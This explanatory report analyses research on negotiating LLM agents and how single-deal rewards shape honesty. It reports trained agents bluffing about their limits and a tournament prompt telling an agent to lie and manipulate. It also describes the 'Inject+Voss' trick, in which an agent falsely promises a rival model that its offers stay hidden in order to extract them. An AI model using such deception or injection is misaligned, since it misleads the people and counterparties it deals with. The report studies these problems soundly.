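Training of this kind often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues stress that dishonesty increased despite such a penalty. However, they gave it a weight of only 0.001, whereas Bergemann and colleagues used 0.05 for a model of the same size. Weights from different training set-ups aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that a stronger penalty might have prevented the increase in dishonesty. It might also have prevented the model from learning to bargain.

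### Bland words and greedy offers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the trained agents did harm through their offers, while their language stayed bland. In two dialogues they published, a buyer who could pay up to $6.17 and a seller who could accept as little as $4.52 negotiated over a 5 kg bag of salt. Before training, the buyer offered its full $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they closed at once at $5.84. After training, the seller asked for $7.00, although it wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties". The deal closed in the second round at $6.50, 33 cents above the buyer's limit.

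That conclusion makes the honesty scores harder to interpret. The judge gave the trained salt seller a 0, the mark for an outright lie about its floor, but the seller's opening message doesn't mention a floor. The lie may have come in the second round, which the researchers didn't publish. Or the judge may have considered it dishonest for the seller to call its $7.00 demand fair. If so, the score partly measures greed, and a lower score doesn't prove that the agent made more false statements. Counting the stated limits that differ from the true ones would help settle this.

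The salt dialogue came from self-play. When neither side knew the other's limit, prices moved towards the seller by 15 per cent of the surplus with GRPO and 23 per cent with CISPO, although equally skilled bargainers might be expected to settle near the middle. With GRPO, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 and the buyer's barely changed; with CISPO, they fell by 0.43 and 0.12. When the jointly trained GRPO model played the buyer against an untrained seller, it lowered the price by only 4.5 per cent of the surplus, and its honesty didn't change significantly. So training on deal value doesn't always lower the honesty score, but in this case it hadn't produced a much tougher bargainer either.

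Joint training also reduced the two sides' combined gains. Every negotiation in the study had a price that suited both, so each failed deal wasted the whole surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say in their main text that self-play reduced the total by up to 0.14 of the surplus. Their appendix, however, reports the 0.14 loss for the jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and a loss of 0.08 for two trained copies facing each other, so the smaller figure seems to be the right one for self-play.

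### Four phases of learning to haggle

Liu and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, as a buyer and tracked how its behavior changed during training. They trained it on 802 products from Amazon price records and tested it on another 128. As in the other study, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus. The untrained model made opening offers close to its full budget, and its behavior went through four phases over the next 60 updates.

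In the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open much lower. Its reward rose quickly because the seller still agreed to deals, now at prices better for the buyer. Between updates 12 and 20, the opening offers became so low that the seller often refused. Conversations grew longer and the share of deals fell to its lowest point, but the reward levelled off rather than falling. A buyer that takes 80 per cent of the surplus in half its negotiations averages 0.4, the same as one that takes 50 per cent in four-fifths of them. Both buyers therefore do equally well under a single-deal reward, although the first leaves far more sellers without a sale.

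From update 20 to update 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. It had learned some moderation from the seller's refusals, much as agents did from a stubborn training partner in the work of Chawla and colleagues. After update 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90 per cent. On the test products, the trained buyer closed 92 per cent of possible deals and took 84 per cent of the surplus in them, compared with 73 per cent and 24 per cent for the untrained model.

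Liu and colleagues call the last phase "advanced persuasion", noting that the conversations grew longer again and that the seller kept agreeing even though the opening offers were once again extreme. This doesn't establish that the buyer's wording persuaded the seller. After so much practice against one fixed seller, the buyer may instead have learned which series of bids that seller tends to accept. Sending the seller the same bids with neutral messages could separate the two explanations. If the seller still gave in, the buyer's skill would lie mostly in its choice of bids.

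### "I can go no higher"

The trained buyer made a false claim with at least one of its bids. In the cologne dialogue, the only one by the trained buyer that Liu and colleagues published, it said it could "go no higher" than $30. Just before that, in its private reasoning for the same turn, it had written that the seller's price of $35 was "still under my budget of $56, so it's viable". Liu and colleagues describe the line as persuasive framing and praise its "tactical finality", but given the stated budget it is a bluff.

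The buyer's $10 opening came from the instructions given to every buyer, which include a sample message about an apple with a list price of $15: "Hello, I'm tight on budget. can you sell it for 10$?" The trained buyer reused this plea, with the same price, for a $70 bottle of cologne. Training does seem to have changed the offer, since the untrained model had the same instructions and opened far higher. But the buyer may have learned to rely on a line its designers supplied rather than to devise an extreme opening of its own. We can't tell from one dialogue how often it did this or how often it bluffed.

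A seller trained in a similar way also made false claims about its limit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by several of the same researchers, a seller has one product and three possible buyers. It can send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it can't bargain with all of them at length. If it sells at price P, its reward is

R = min{1, (P − C) / (L − C)}

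where C is its cost and L is the public list price. It scores 0 if it sells nothing and −1 if it breaks the rules, for instance by offering to sell below cost. The buyers were copies of the bargain-hunting model that Liu and colleagues had trained.

One test product was a stroller caddy that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The trained seller told one buyer, "I cannot accept less than list price," and told another that it couldn't go below $34.99. It then sold the caddy to the first buyer for $32.50, which earned it about 0.85, the $13.75 profit divided by the $16.24 gap between cost and list price. Its claim was false whether it referred to shop policy or to cost, and the first buyer could see that by the end of the conversation.

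This seller's training followed a different course from the four phases and had no deadlock phase. For the first 12 updates, it mainly learned not to sell below cost. Until about update 30, it closed more deals at prices barely above cost. It then began to hold out for higher prices and pick out the buyer with the largest budget. Hard openings emerged in both experiments, but at different stages of training. In the standard test, the trained seller closed 82.8 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 35.5 per cent for the untrained model, and 99.5 per cent of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget, compared with 57.1 per cent.

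A seller with several customers can also bluff by claiming that someone else has offered more. The buyers in this study couldn't see each other's conversations, so they couldn't have checked such a claim, and the reward didn't penalize it. In the opening exchange over the caddy, however, the trained seller didn't mention any other buyer. It just repeated the list price and waited for someone to raise their bid. The researchers measured prices, deals and the choice of buyer, but not truthfulness. Their results show that the seller could get high prices by simpler means, but not whether it learned to invent rival bids.

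### When reward training softened the bargaining

When Bergemann and colleagues trained models with rewards, they got nearly the opposite result. They first had two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had conducted with itself. Imitation alone made them hard bargainers. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 per cent, while the larger model became so demanding as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 per cent.

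The researchers then trained both models with GRPO, again with GPT-4.1 as the partner. The smaller buyer's share fell back to 20 per cent. The larger seller closed 99 per cent of its deals, but its share of the surplus returned to 40 per cent, about where it had started. Reward training undid most of the toughness the models had learned by imitation.

The reward itself is one likely cause. The maximum reward was 2.5 points, of which at most 1 came from the share of the surplus. The other 1.5 points were for well-formed commands, commands that ran properly, and consistent behavior, such as not accepting an offer worse than one the model had already rejected. Bergemann and colleagues also blame the lack of a penalty for bad deals. A deal at a loss earned 0 for surplus, the same as a sensible decision to walk away, so the models had little reason to be selective and learned to close deals.

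Other differences between the studies could matter as much. GPT-4.1 was probably harder to pressure than the untrained Qwen models in the other experiments. The larger seller failed in half of its negotiations when reward training began, so it could gain a lot just by reaching agreement. Liao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents also failed to close many deals at first, and they too learned mainly to close them. Bergemann and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time. Their experiment shows that a reward that includes deal value need not produce a harder bargainer, but because they didn't measure honesty, it can't show whether the models became more truthful as they softened.

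### Other counterparts

Liu and colleagues also tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a stronger OpenAI model that it hadn't encountered in training. The buyer's deal rate fell to 75.0 per cent, from 92 per cent against the Qwen seller it had trained with. An untrained GPT-5.4 buyer reached a deal with the same GPT-5.4 seller in 91.4 per cent of negotiations. The trained buyer still had the higher average reward, 0.41 compared with 0.18, because it paid much less when it did buy. It also closed more deals than the untrained version of the same Qwen model, which managed only 60.5 per cent. But a company that chose between the trained buyer and the GPT-5.4 buyer by reward alone would pick the one that failed to reach a deal in a quarter of its negotiations.

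Liu and colleagues' exact reward figures may be unreliable. They report 0.408 for the trained buyer both as its average reward over all negotiations and as its average share of the surplus in completed deals. Both figures can't be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed and counted as 0. The deal rates don't depend on these averages.

The multi-buyer seller also became choosier in an unfamiliar market. With five buyers, freer opening bids and more varied budgets, it closed 70.7 per cent of its negotiations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 closed 95.1 per cent. The trained seller's average reward was still higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.40. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* calls this "strategic selectivity". Another model, Kimi-K2.6, closed 96 per cent in the same test, so most of the sales that the trained seller missed were possible. Whether it was right to hold out depends on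 the value of a lost customer, which the reward sets at 0.

Liu and colleagues also tested their buyer on a seller instructed to act desperate and plead for a better price. The trained buyer's average reward fell only from 0.77 to 0.70, though its deal rate dropped from 92 to 77 per cent. Liu and colleagues consider its firmness a strength and criticise other models for "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4's reward also hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.38, so it had given the pleading seller little more than it gave an ordinary one. The trained buyer bargained harder with everyone. We can't tell from this test whether it would go easier on a seller who was really in trouble, because the pleading was an act and the seller's costs were the same as before.

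None of these four studies tested its trained agents with people. This is a serious gap because the Deal or No Deal agents also looked successful until they negotiated with people instead of a simulated partner. The models were small by 2026 standards and the products were mostly ordinary consumer goods, so larger models or higher stakes could change the results in either direction. The counterparts also had no memory of earlier deals, so the buyer who paid $32.50 for the stroller caddy, after the seller said it couldn't accept less than $34.99, couldn't use that experience in a later negotiation.

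## What do agents do when only their instructions tell them to win the deal?

Agents not trained to bargain will lie and make extreme demands when their instructions call for it, but this doesn't reliably earn them more. In a tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between language models, counterparts repeatedly walked away from one openly ruthless agent, while an agent that used several of the same tactics in a friendly tone did well. In a smaller market, where models traded people's real belongings, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, and the choice of model mattered more.

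### A tournament of written instructions

Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT ran the tournament with three colleagues in February 2025, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) summarises the results. Each entrant wrote a prompt, without training a model. The organisers gave every prompt to the same model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to act only on the entrant's advice. Differences between the agents therefore came mostly from their instructions.

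In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles. When price was the only issue, agents earned the difference between the price and their best alternative, or nothing if the talks failed. The contracts covered several issues, and each side could earn up to 3,500 points, or 500 if the talks failed.

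The organisers told entrants that they would also judge agents on the total value created, the counterpart's impression and the number of messages. This gave many entrants a reason to make their agents pleasant, which a single-deal reward wouldn't have done. Some ignored it and instructed their agents to win at any cost.

To measure style, the organisers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and attention to the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own interests, including advice on anchoring and on using one's alternatives as leverage. A prompt could score high on both. One of the organisers rated a fifth of the prompts as a check, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

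These scores describe what the entrant asked for, which may differ from how the agent behaved. Entrants also chose their own styles, so the warm prompts may have been better in other respects too. One prompt that scored 0 for both warmth and dominance read, in full, "Be the worst negotiator possible".

### Warm agents closed more deals but took less from each

The table below compares an agent whose prompt scored 80 with one whose prompt scored 20, using the organisers' estimates. "No clear effect" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

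| Negotiation | Average earnings | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, closed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, closed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$7 | −$7 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Used chair | $28 | +$4 | No clear effect | +$4 | +$5 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +134 points | −40 points | No clear effect | +34 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +271 points | −107 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

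Warm agents earned more overall in all four negotiations because fewer of their talks failed, but in three of the four they earned less per closed deal. The hardest-bargaining Deal or No Deal agent got better deals from people but reached agreement less often.

Warmth also raised the two sides' combined points, by about 400 for the job contract and 600 for the rental contract. But it made no clear difference to the total among contracts that closed. Warm agents were apparently no better at finding trades that suited both sides, and combined points rose because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

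An agent's warmth helped the other side even more than it helped the agent. In the negotiation over the used table, 60 extra points of warmth were worth about $7 to the agent and $16 to its counterpart. The counterpart also gained more in the other three negotiations, but the gap was smaller.

These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together account for about 1 per cent or less of the variation in earnings between negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones, which is a fair description of the averages but doesn't help much in predicting any single negotiation.

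Vaccaro compares the result to Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which cooperative strategies did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player has a reason to betray the other. But Axelrod's players met the same opponent over many rounds, so a player who was betrayed could retaliate. The MIT agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. Warmth helped them by keeping the other side negotiating during a single deal, and the MIT tournament couldn't show whether it would also have helped them in the next one.

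Prompts from the 157 people who entered both rounds became less warm and more dominant after the organisers showed them how their first agents had performed. Yet in the first round, warmth had raised earnings and dominance had made no clear difference. The organisers suspect that competitive pressure led people to favour dominance. If so, people trying to improve a score moved towards harder bargaining even without a training algorithm.

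### What the counterparts' ratings measured

After each negotiation, the counterpart agent answered a standard questionnaire on subjective value, which covers how a negotiator feels about the outcome, the process and the relationship. Sixty extra points of warmth raised these ratings by roughly half a point, from averages between 4.4 and 5.1 in the four negotiations. This might suggest that ruthless agents left their counterparts resentful.

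When a deal closed, counterparts gave an average rating of about 5.7 whatever the agent's style, and a 60-point difference in the agent's warmth changed the rating by less than 0.03. Even counterparts that signed a bad deal with a bullying agent gave almost the same rating as those that signed with a friendly one. Nearly all the dissatisfaction came from negotiations that failed.

People might well have answered the questionnaire differently. To check, the organisers took 228 negotiations involving people, had a model fill in the questionnaire from each person's point of view, and compared its answers with the person's own. The correlation was 0.58, so the model captured part of what people felt but missed much of it. The tournament's ratings are therefore weak evidence about grievances that outlast a signed deal.

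### One chair, several sellers

The organisers published sample negotiations over the used chair. The seller could return it to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, which left a surplus of $80.

One seller, "The Art of the Deal", scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its instructions included "You lie, deceive, and manipulate to win at all costs", along with advice to invent competition, issue ultimatums and make personal attacks. It opened by claiming that it couldn't sell for less than $150, turned down $125, and called the next offer of $120 "laughable". The buyer left to buy from the shop. The rejected $125 was $5 more than the buyer needed to pay elsewhere, so accepting it would have given the seller more than the entire surplus.

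It also lied badly, twice mentioning that the shop would pay it only $40 while it was holding out for $140. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from this agent and that it earned little as a result.

The seller agent "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions put rapport above everything else, but also told it to use whatever it learned "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". They told it to open with an extreme price, ignore the other side's first offer and never reveal its own limit. It also asked $150 for the chair. It praised the buyer's plans for the living room and said it felt that $125 was "a bit lower than I can go", although it could have gone down to $40. The buyer, who had mentioned the shop's $120 price at the start, paid $126 for the chair and a small cushion, and thanked the seller.

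Both sellers anchored at $150 and made false claims about their limits. The polite one got $6 more than the buyer would have paid at the shop, so a warm prompt doesn't necessarily restrain an agent. The two buyers were different agents, so we can't tell from these conversations how much of the difference was due to tone. Across the tournament, Therapist 2.0 closed deals and earned well, and its counterparts reported on the questionnaire that they were satisfied. A person who overpaid in this way might feel less satisfied after learning the shop's price.

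By contrast, a less ambitious seller, "Mr. Nice Guy", opened at $100 and accepted $80, which split the surplus evenly. It scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance.

Another entrant, "Inject+Voss", exploited the way language models follow instructions. It asked its counterpart to list its first, second and final offers, falsely promising that these "will not be visible to me". In the published example, the buyer revealed that it would go up to $120, and the seller accepted that price at once. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The agent came second in the tournament for value claimed but in the bottom 12 per cent for counterparts' ratings. Those ratings mostly reflected failed talks, so the low rank may have had less to do with the trick than with the agent's other instructions, which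 told it to reject any ordinary offer until the other side had repeated it five times.

### When one side has the better agent

A counterpart can punish ruthlessness only if it has an alternative to the deal. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. The MIT tournament couldn't test another imbalance, where one side has a less capable agent, because every agent ran on the same model.

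Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold goods for people. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then negotiated for the employees without further human involvement. Four versions of the market ran at the same time, and the employees later exchanged the goods from one of them, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

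In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps were sizeable because the median price was only $12. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with work by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) on model size and negotiating ability.

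Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and rival bidders pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. These are selected examples. The averages may also partly reflect Opus picking better opportunities as well as bargaining better, since buyers were not assigned to sellers at random. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 with Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 with Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated advantage of an Opus buyer, so it probably also reflects differences in the items for sale.

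A higher price doesn't show that Opus bluffed or misled anyone, because Anthropic measured prices and deals but not honesty. Opus needed only a higher opening price and a second bidder to sell the ruby for more, but the weaker side still lost money.

### Did the losing side notice?

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. But if the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, complaints from Haiku's buyers and Haiku's sellers could cancel out in the average.

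Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This split could easily arise by chance, but it leans towards people recognizing when they got the better deal. The survey shows that the disadvantage wasn't glaring, but with so few participants, it can't rule out that many people sensed it.

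A customer who doesn't notice at first might find out later by comparing prices or switching to a better agent of their own. These employees could see the results of all four markets, which made the comparison easier for them than for an ordinary customer.

### Instructions to be aggressive

Some employees asked for hard bargaining, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". But another employee reminded his agent that the other traders were coworkers and that he wanted them to think of him as nice, "not a haggler". That instruction gave the agent a reason to take into account what happened after the deal.

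Aggressive instructions had little measurable effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Adjusting for that reduced the difference to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers weren't clearly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The agents could follow unusual instructions. One employee, Rowan, asked his agent to bargain as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It told the market that a bicycle "would just turn everything around for this poor, tired cowboy", and in the same message announced that it had up to $100 to spend. An Opus seller asked about $75 for a broken folding bike, the cowboy offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another version of the market, a Haiku seller sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The hardship was made up, and it evidently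 affected the price less than the seller's model did.

These results conflict with the MIT tournament less than they seem to. MIT entrants could write pages of strategy, and the organisers told the model to forget everything else. The employees gave brief preferences in an interview, and their agents kept Claude's usual behaviour and worked with prices people had already set. Anthropic also didn't assign the aggressive style at random, and it notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

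### Agents that know more than they use

Exploiting a counterpart takes skill that models often lack if they haven't been trained to negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents negotiated over several issues at once. They often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use that knowledge to get something in return for what they gave up. Their concessions were only weakly tied to the other side's, and opening offers still influenced the result.

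Feigned interest works only if the agent gets something in return for its sham concession. An agent that guesses what the other side wants and simply gives it won't manage that exchange. Hard anchoring takes much less planning and should work well against agents that are so easily swayed by opening offers.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also found little strategy in several small OpenAI models. Most leaned towards either the buyer or the seller whatever the situation. Active listening and empathetic questions, which Therapist 2.0 was prompted to use, made up 30 per cent of the strategies people used and less than 5 per cent of any model's. Yet some of the models, most often o4-mini, claimed to have alternatives that they didn't. An agent can be dishonest in this way without being a good bargainer, because such a lie takes only a sentence, whereas using a counterpart's priorities means keeping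 track of them over several turns.

Stronger models can bluff more profitably, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it sold bread. Training can also teach a model to use information it already has. Even when Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their untrained Qwen model the other side's limit, it got much worse prices than it did after training. The untrained model may have bargained mildly more from lack of skill than from regard for its counterpart.

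## Why does a single-deal reward miss the costs to future deals?

A single-deal reward misses the costs to future deals because nothing that happens after the deal can change the score. The reward neither encourages nor penalizes damage to a relationship, so any tactic that wins a better price raises the score, even if it harms the relationship. More training can't correct this if the agent never meets a counterpart who remembers how it behaved. Counting later deals in the reward helps only if counterparts discover bad treatment and respond to it, so a bluff they seldom discover can still increase the agent's total reward.

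### The missing term

Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders from the same supplier every month. Let s stand for how much the supplier trusts the agent at the start of a deal, a for the way the agent bargains, and r(s, a) for what the deal is worth to the company on average. An agent with a single-deal objective chooses a to maximise

r(s, a)

The long-run objective also counts later deals. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that the two parties will deal again after this one. Let s′ be the supplier's trust after the deal, and V(s′) the total value the company can expect from all later deals, given that trust. The agent should then maximise the average of

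r(s, a) + δ × V(s′)

The extra term is the value of the trust that the agent leaves behind, multiplied by the chance of another deal.

Training favours whichever move scores better than the alternatives, so what counts is the difference between two ways of bargaining. For honesty and bluffing, the long-run difference is

[r(s, honesty) − r(s, bluff)] + δ × [V(trust after honesty) − V(trust after a bluff)]

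If a bluff works, the agent earns more from the current deal than it would by being honest. But if bluffing reduces trust, the agent earns less from future deals. It should be honest when that future loss is larger than the immediate gain.

Ordinary training removes the second part in two ways. The score stops at the deal, which has the same effect as setting δ to 0. The training program also resets the counterpart, so the next negotiation starts at the same level of trust, s₀, whatever the agent did in the last one. The second bracket is then V(s₀) − V(s₀) = 0. Because of this reset, developers can't restore the second part just by adding rewards from later episodes to the score. With δ at 0.9, honesty and bluffing would both add the same 0.9 × V(s₀), and bluffing would still score higher by exactly what it gained in the current deal.

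Many training methods also use a critic, a second model that learns to predict how much reward is still to come. A better critic wouldn't help, because training would never show it what deals are worth with a distrustful counterpart. Even a perfect critic would predict that a bluff loses no reward after the deal ends, and in the training environment it would be right. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it "even given infinite capacity and training experience". The incentive to keep a counterpart's trust is hidden in this sense when each episode starts afresh.

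### A bluff worth two points

Suppose an honest deal is worth 5 to the principal and a deal won by bluffing is worth 7. After each bluff, the counterpart discovers it with probability p. Once that happens, the counterpart is so wary that every later deal is worth only 3, however the agent behaves.

An agent that is always honest can expect

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ)

If B is the value of bluffing in every deal, then

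B = 7 + δ × [p × 3 / (1 − δ) + (1 − p) × B]

The agent earns 7 today. If there is another deal, it either faces a wary counterpart from then on or is back where it started. Solving for B gives

B = [7 + 3pδ / (1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)]

When δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 50 whether p is 0.5 or 0.1. Constant bluffing is worth about 37 when p is 0.5 and about 51 when p is 0.1.

The point at which honesty starts to pay follows from comparing one bluff with its cost. A bluff gains 2 today. If the counterpart discovers it, the agent loses 2 in every later deal, and the average number of later deals is δ / (1 − δ). Honesty wins if

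p × 2 × δ / (1 − δ) > 2

which simplifies to δ > 1 / (1 + p). In terms of deals, the relationship must last for more than 1 + 1/p of them on average, counting the present one.

| Chance that the counterpart discovers a bluff | Honesty pays if δ exceeds | Average length of relationship at that δ | Constant bluffing at δ = 0.9 | Constant honesty at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 deals | 34 | 50 |
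| 50% | 0.67 | 3 deals | 37 | 50 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 5 deals | 42 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 11 deals | 51 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 101 deals | 67 | 50 |

With δ at 0, bluffing beats honesty by 7 to 5 in every row. But in the 50 per cent row, an agent that bluffs once and then deals honestly can expect 7 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30), or 43, compared with 50 if it never bluffs. A single-deal reward includes the 2 it gains today but not the 9 it loses later.

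In the bottom two rows, an agent with perfect long-run foresight would bluff, just as one trained on single deals would, because the counterpart so rarely finds out. This matters for claims about reservation prices, which the other side may never be able to check. A longer horizon removes one reason for bluffing but doesn't by itself make an agent honest.

Training on long-run value could also change which tactics an agent prefers. If extreme opening offers cause offence, the loss in later deals is almost certain, while a false claim about a budget may stay hidden for years. If both tactics gained the same amount today and caused the same loss once noticed, an agent trained on long-run value would have more reason to give up the extreme offer than the lie.

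The results also depend on how counterparts respond to a bluff they discover. If they stop dealing with the agent, later deals are worth 0 instead of 3, and bluffing with a 10 per cent chance of discovery is worth about 37, compared with 50 for honesty. If they forgive the agent after one bad deal, a bluff reduces the value of later deals by at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, so bluffing is worth more than honesty even when discovery is certain. The example doesn't show which response is realistic, since that depends on how people behave in later dealings.

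### Four ways a cost can go missing

A single-deal reward leaves out a tactic's effects on later deals. Krueger and colleagues isolated this problem in a game where a learner either cooperates or defects on each turn. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one, so always cooperating averages 0 per turn and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers credited each move only with its immediate reward. Learners trained with REINFORCE, the method that Facebook used in 2017, almost always defected, even though each defection lowered their next reward. An agent trained on live negotiations with customers who remember it could fail in the same way if its developers scored each deal separately.

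Krueger and colleagues considered this a good result, since they wanted to keep learners such as news recommenders from manipulating users for later gain. In bargaining, a principal would usually want the agent to follow the hidden incentive. They also found exceptions in population-based training, where several learners train side by side and copies of the strongest fifth periodically replace the weakest fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier moves, so selection often favoured them. A company that trained its agent deal by deal but kept whichever version earned most over a year might reward trustworthiness in the same way.

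Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also accidentally led to cooperation in three of five runs. A learner that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous turn too, so its estimate for cooperation includes rewards from its earlier moves. The choice of algorithm can thus make an agent learn from some of a cost that the reward was designed to leave out, though a principal could hardly rely on this.

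**The counterpart doesn't remember earlier deals.** Chawla and colleagues' agents could learn some moderation from a stubborn partner because the conversation serves as memory within a deal. The usual training programs carry nothing over between deals, so even the agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained jointly could practise indefinitely without facing a partner who remembered being cheated.

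**The simulated partner is too agreeable.** A partner may have a full record of earlier deals and still not respond to bad treatment. In the worked example, the counterpart would discover the bluff but keep offering deals worth 5, so the agent would lose nothing. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in 2017, when they noted that their simulated partner didn't capture people's readiness to walk out.

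More capable language models aren't reliably better at simulating customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative and too uniform. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On an index of how closely the models' behaviour and feedback resembled people's, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

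*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies that found simulated users predictable and cooperative. Those users simulated customers seeking help, and a model told to bargain hard may object more readily. But a developer who gave a simulated negotiating partner a memory of past deals would still need to check that it retaliates or refuses to deal after past mistreatment about as often as people do.

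Zhou and colleagues also asked people to rate the agent, including on whether they would use it again. The test's pass-or-fail score, which depended only on the final state of the company's database, was largely unrelated to their ratings. An agent could therefore pass the test even if the customer would not use it again, just as a buyer could get a good price from a supplier who then refuses future deals.

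**The harm falls on someone else.** A counterpart may retaliate in a way that doesn't affect the agent's score. For example, a cheated supplier may deliver late when the score covers only purchase prices. Other copies of the same model can also be harmed, because a customer who catches one copy bluffing may distrust them all. Suppose a bluff gains 2 points for the copy that makes it, customers discover half of all bluffs, and each discovery makes ten other copies lose one point each. The other copies then lose a total of 5 points per bluff on average.

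Pooling the rewards of all the copies into one training run wouldn't necessarily help. The algorithm credits each result to the moves made in that negotiation, so poor results with suspicious customers would count against the copies that met them, not the copy that bluffed. GRPO only compares attempts at the same negotiation, so a bad reputation that lowered every attempt's reward by the same amount would have no effect on training.

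The closest experimental evidence comes from what Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. They rotated learners through copies of an environment, so that each learner inherited the consequences of another's moves. This removed most of the cooperation that population-based training had produced in the test game, because a learner that cooperated now helped its successor. The technique didn't work well in a simulated news service, so separating actions from their consequences doesn't always hide an incentive. Still, the test game resembles the situation of a company that assigns a new agent to each negotiation with the same supplier.

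Any one of these four problems can remove the penalty for relationship-damaging tactics. An agent with a long-run reward and a counterpart that remembers may still learn to bluff if the counterpart never objects or if its objection reaches a different agent.

### Cooperation because of later deals

Economists have studied the long-run objective for decades, usually through the prisoner's dilemma. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) analyses games that the same players repeat without end. Its discount factor, δ, measures how much players value the next round relative to the current one, and works mathematically like the probability that the game continues. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, when δ is below 0.5, the only stable outcome is for both players to defect in every round. Once δ reaches 0.5, they can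 sustain cooperation by cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on, because the loss of all later cooperation at least offsets the gain from one betrayal.

The general result extends well beyond this game. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the other could force on them, in the sense that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed. Defecting in every round is also stable, since neither player can do better by cooperating alone. Uneven arrangements can be stable too, as when a weaker supplier accepts poor terms year after year because the alternatives are worse.

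Fudenberg and Maskin mostly assume that players can see what others did in earlier rounds. They mention other work showing that patience may not have the same effect when players can't observe each other's moves and the results depend partly on chance. A bluff about a reservation price is hard to observe because a supplier who gets a low price can't easily tell whether the buyer lied or had a small budget. Punishing every low price would also punish honest buyers.

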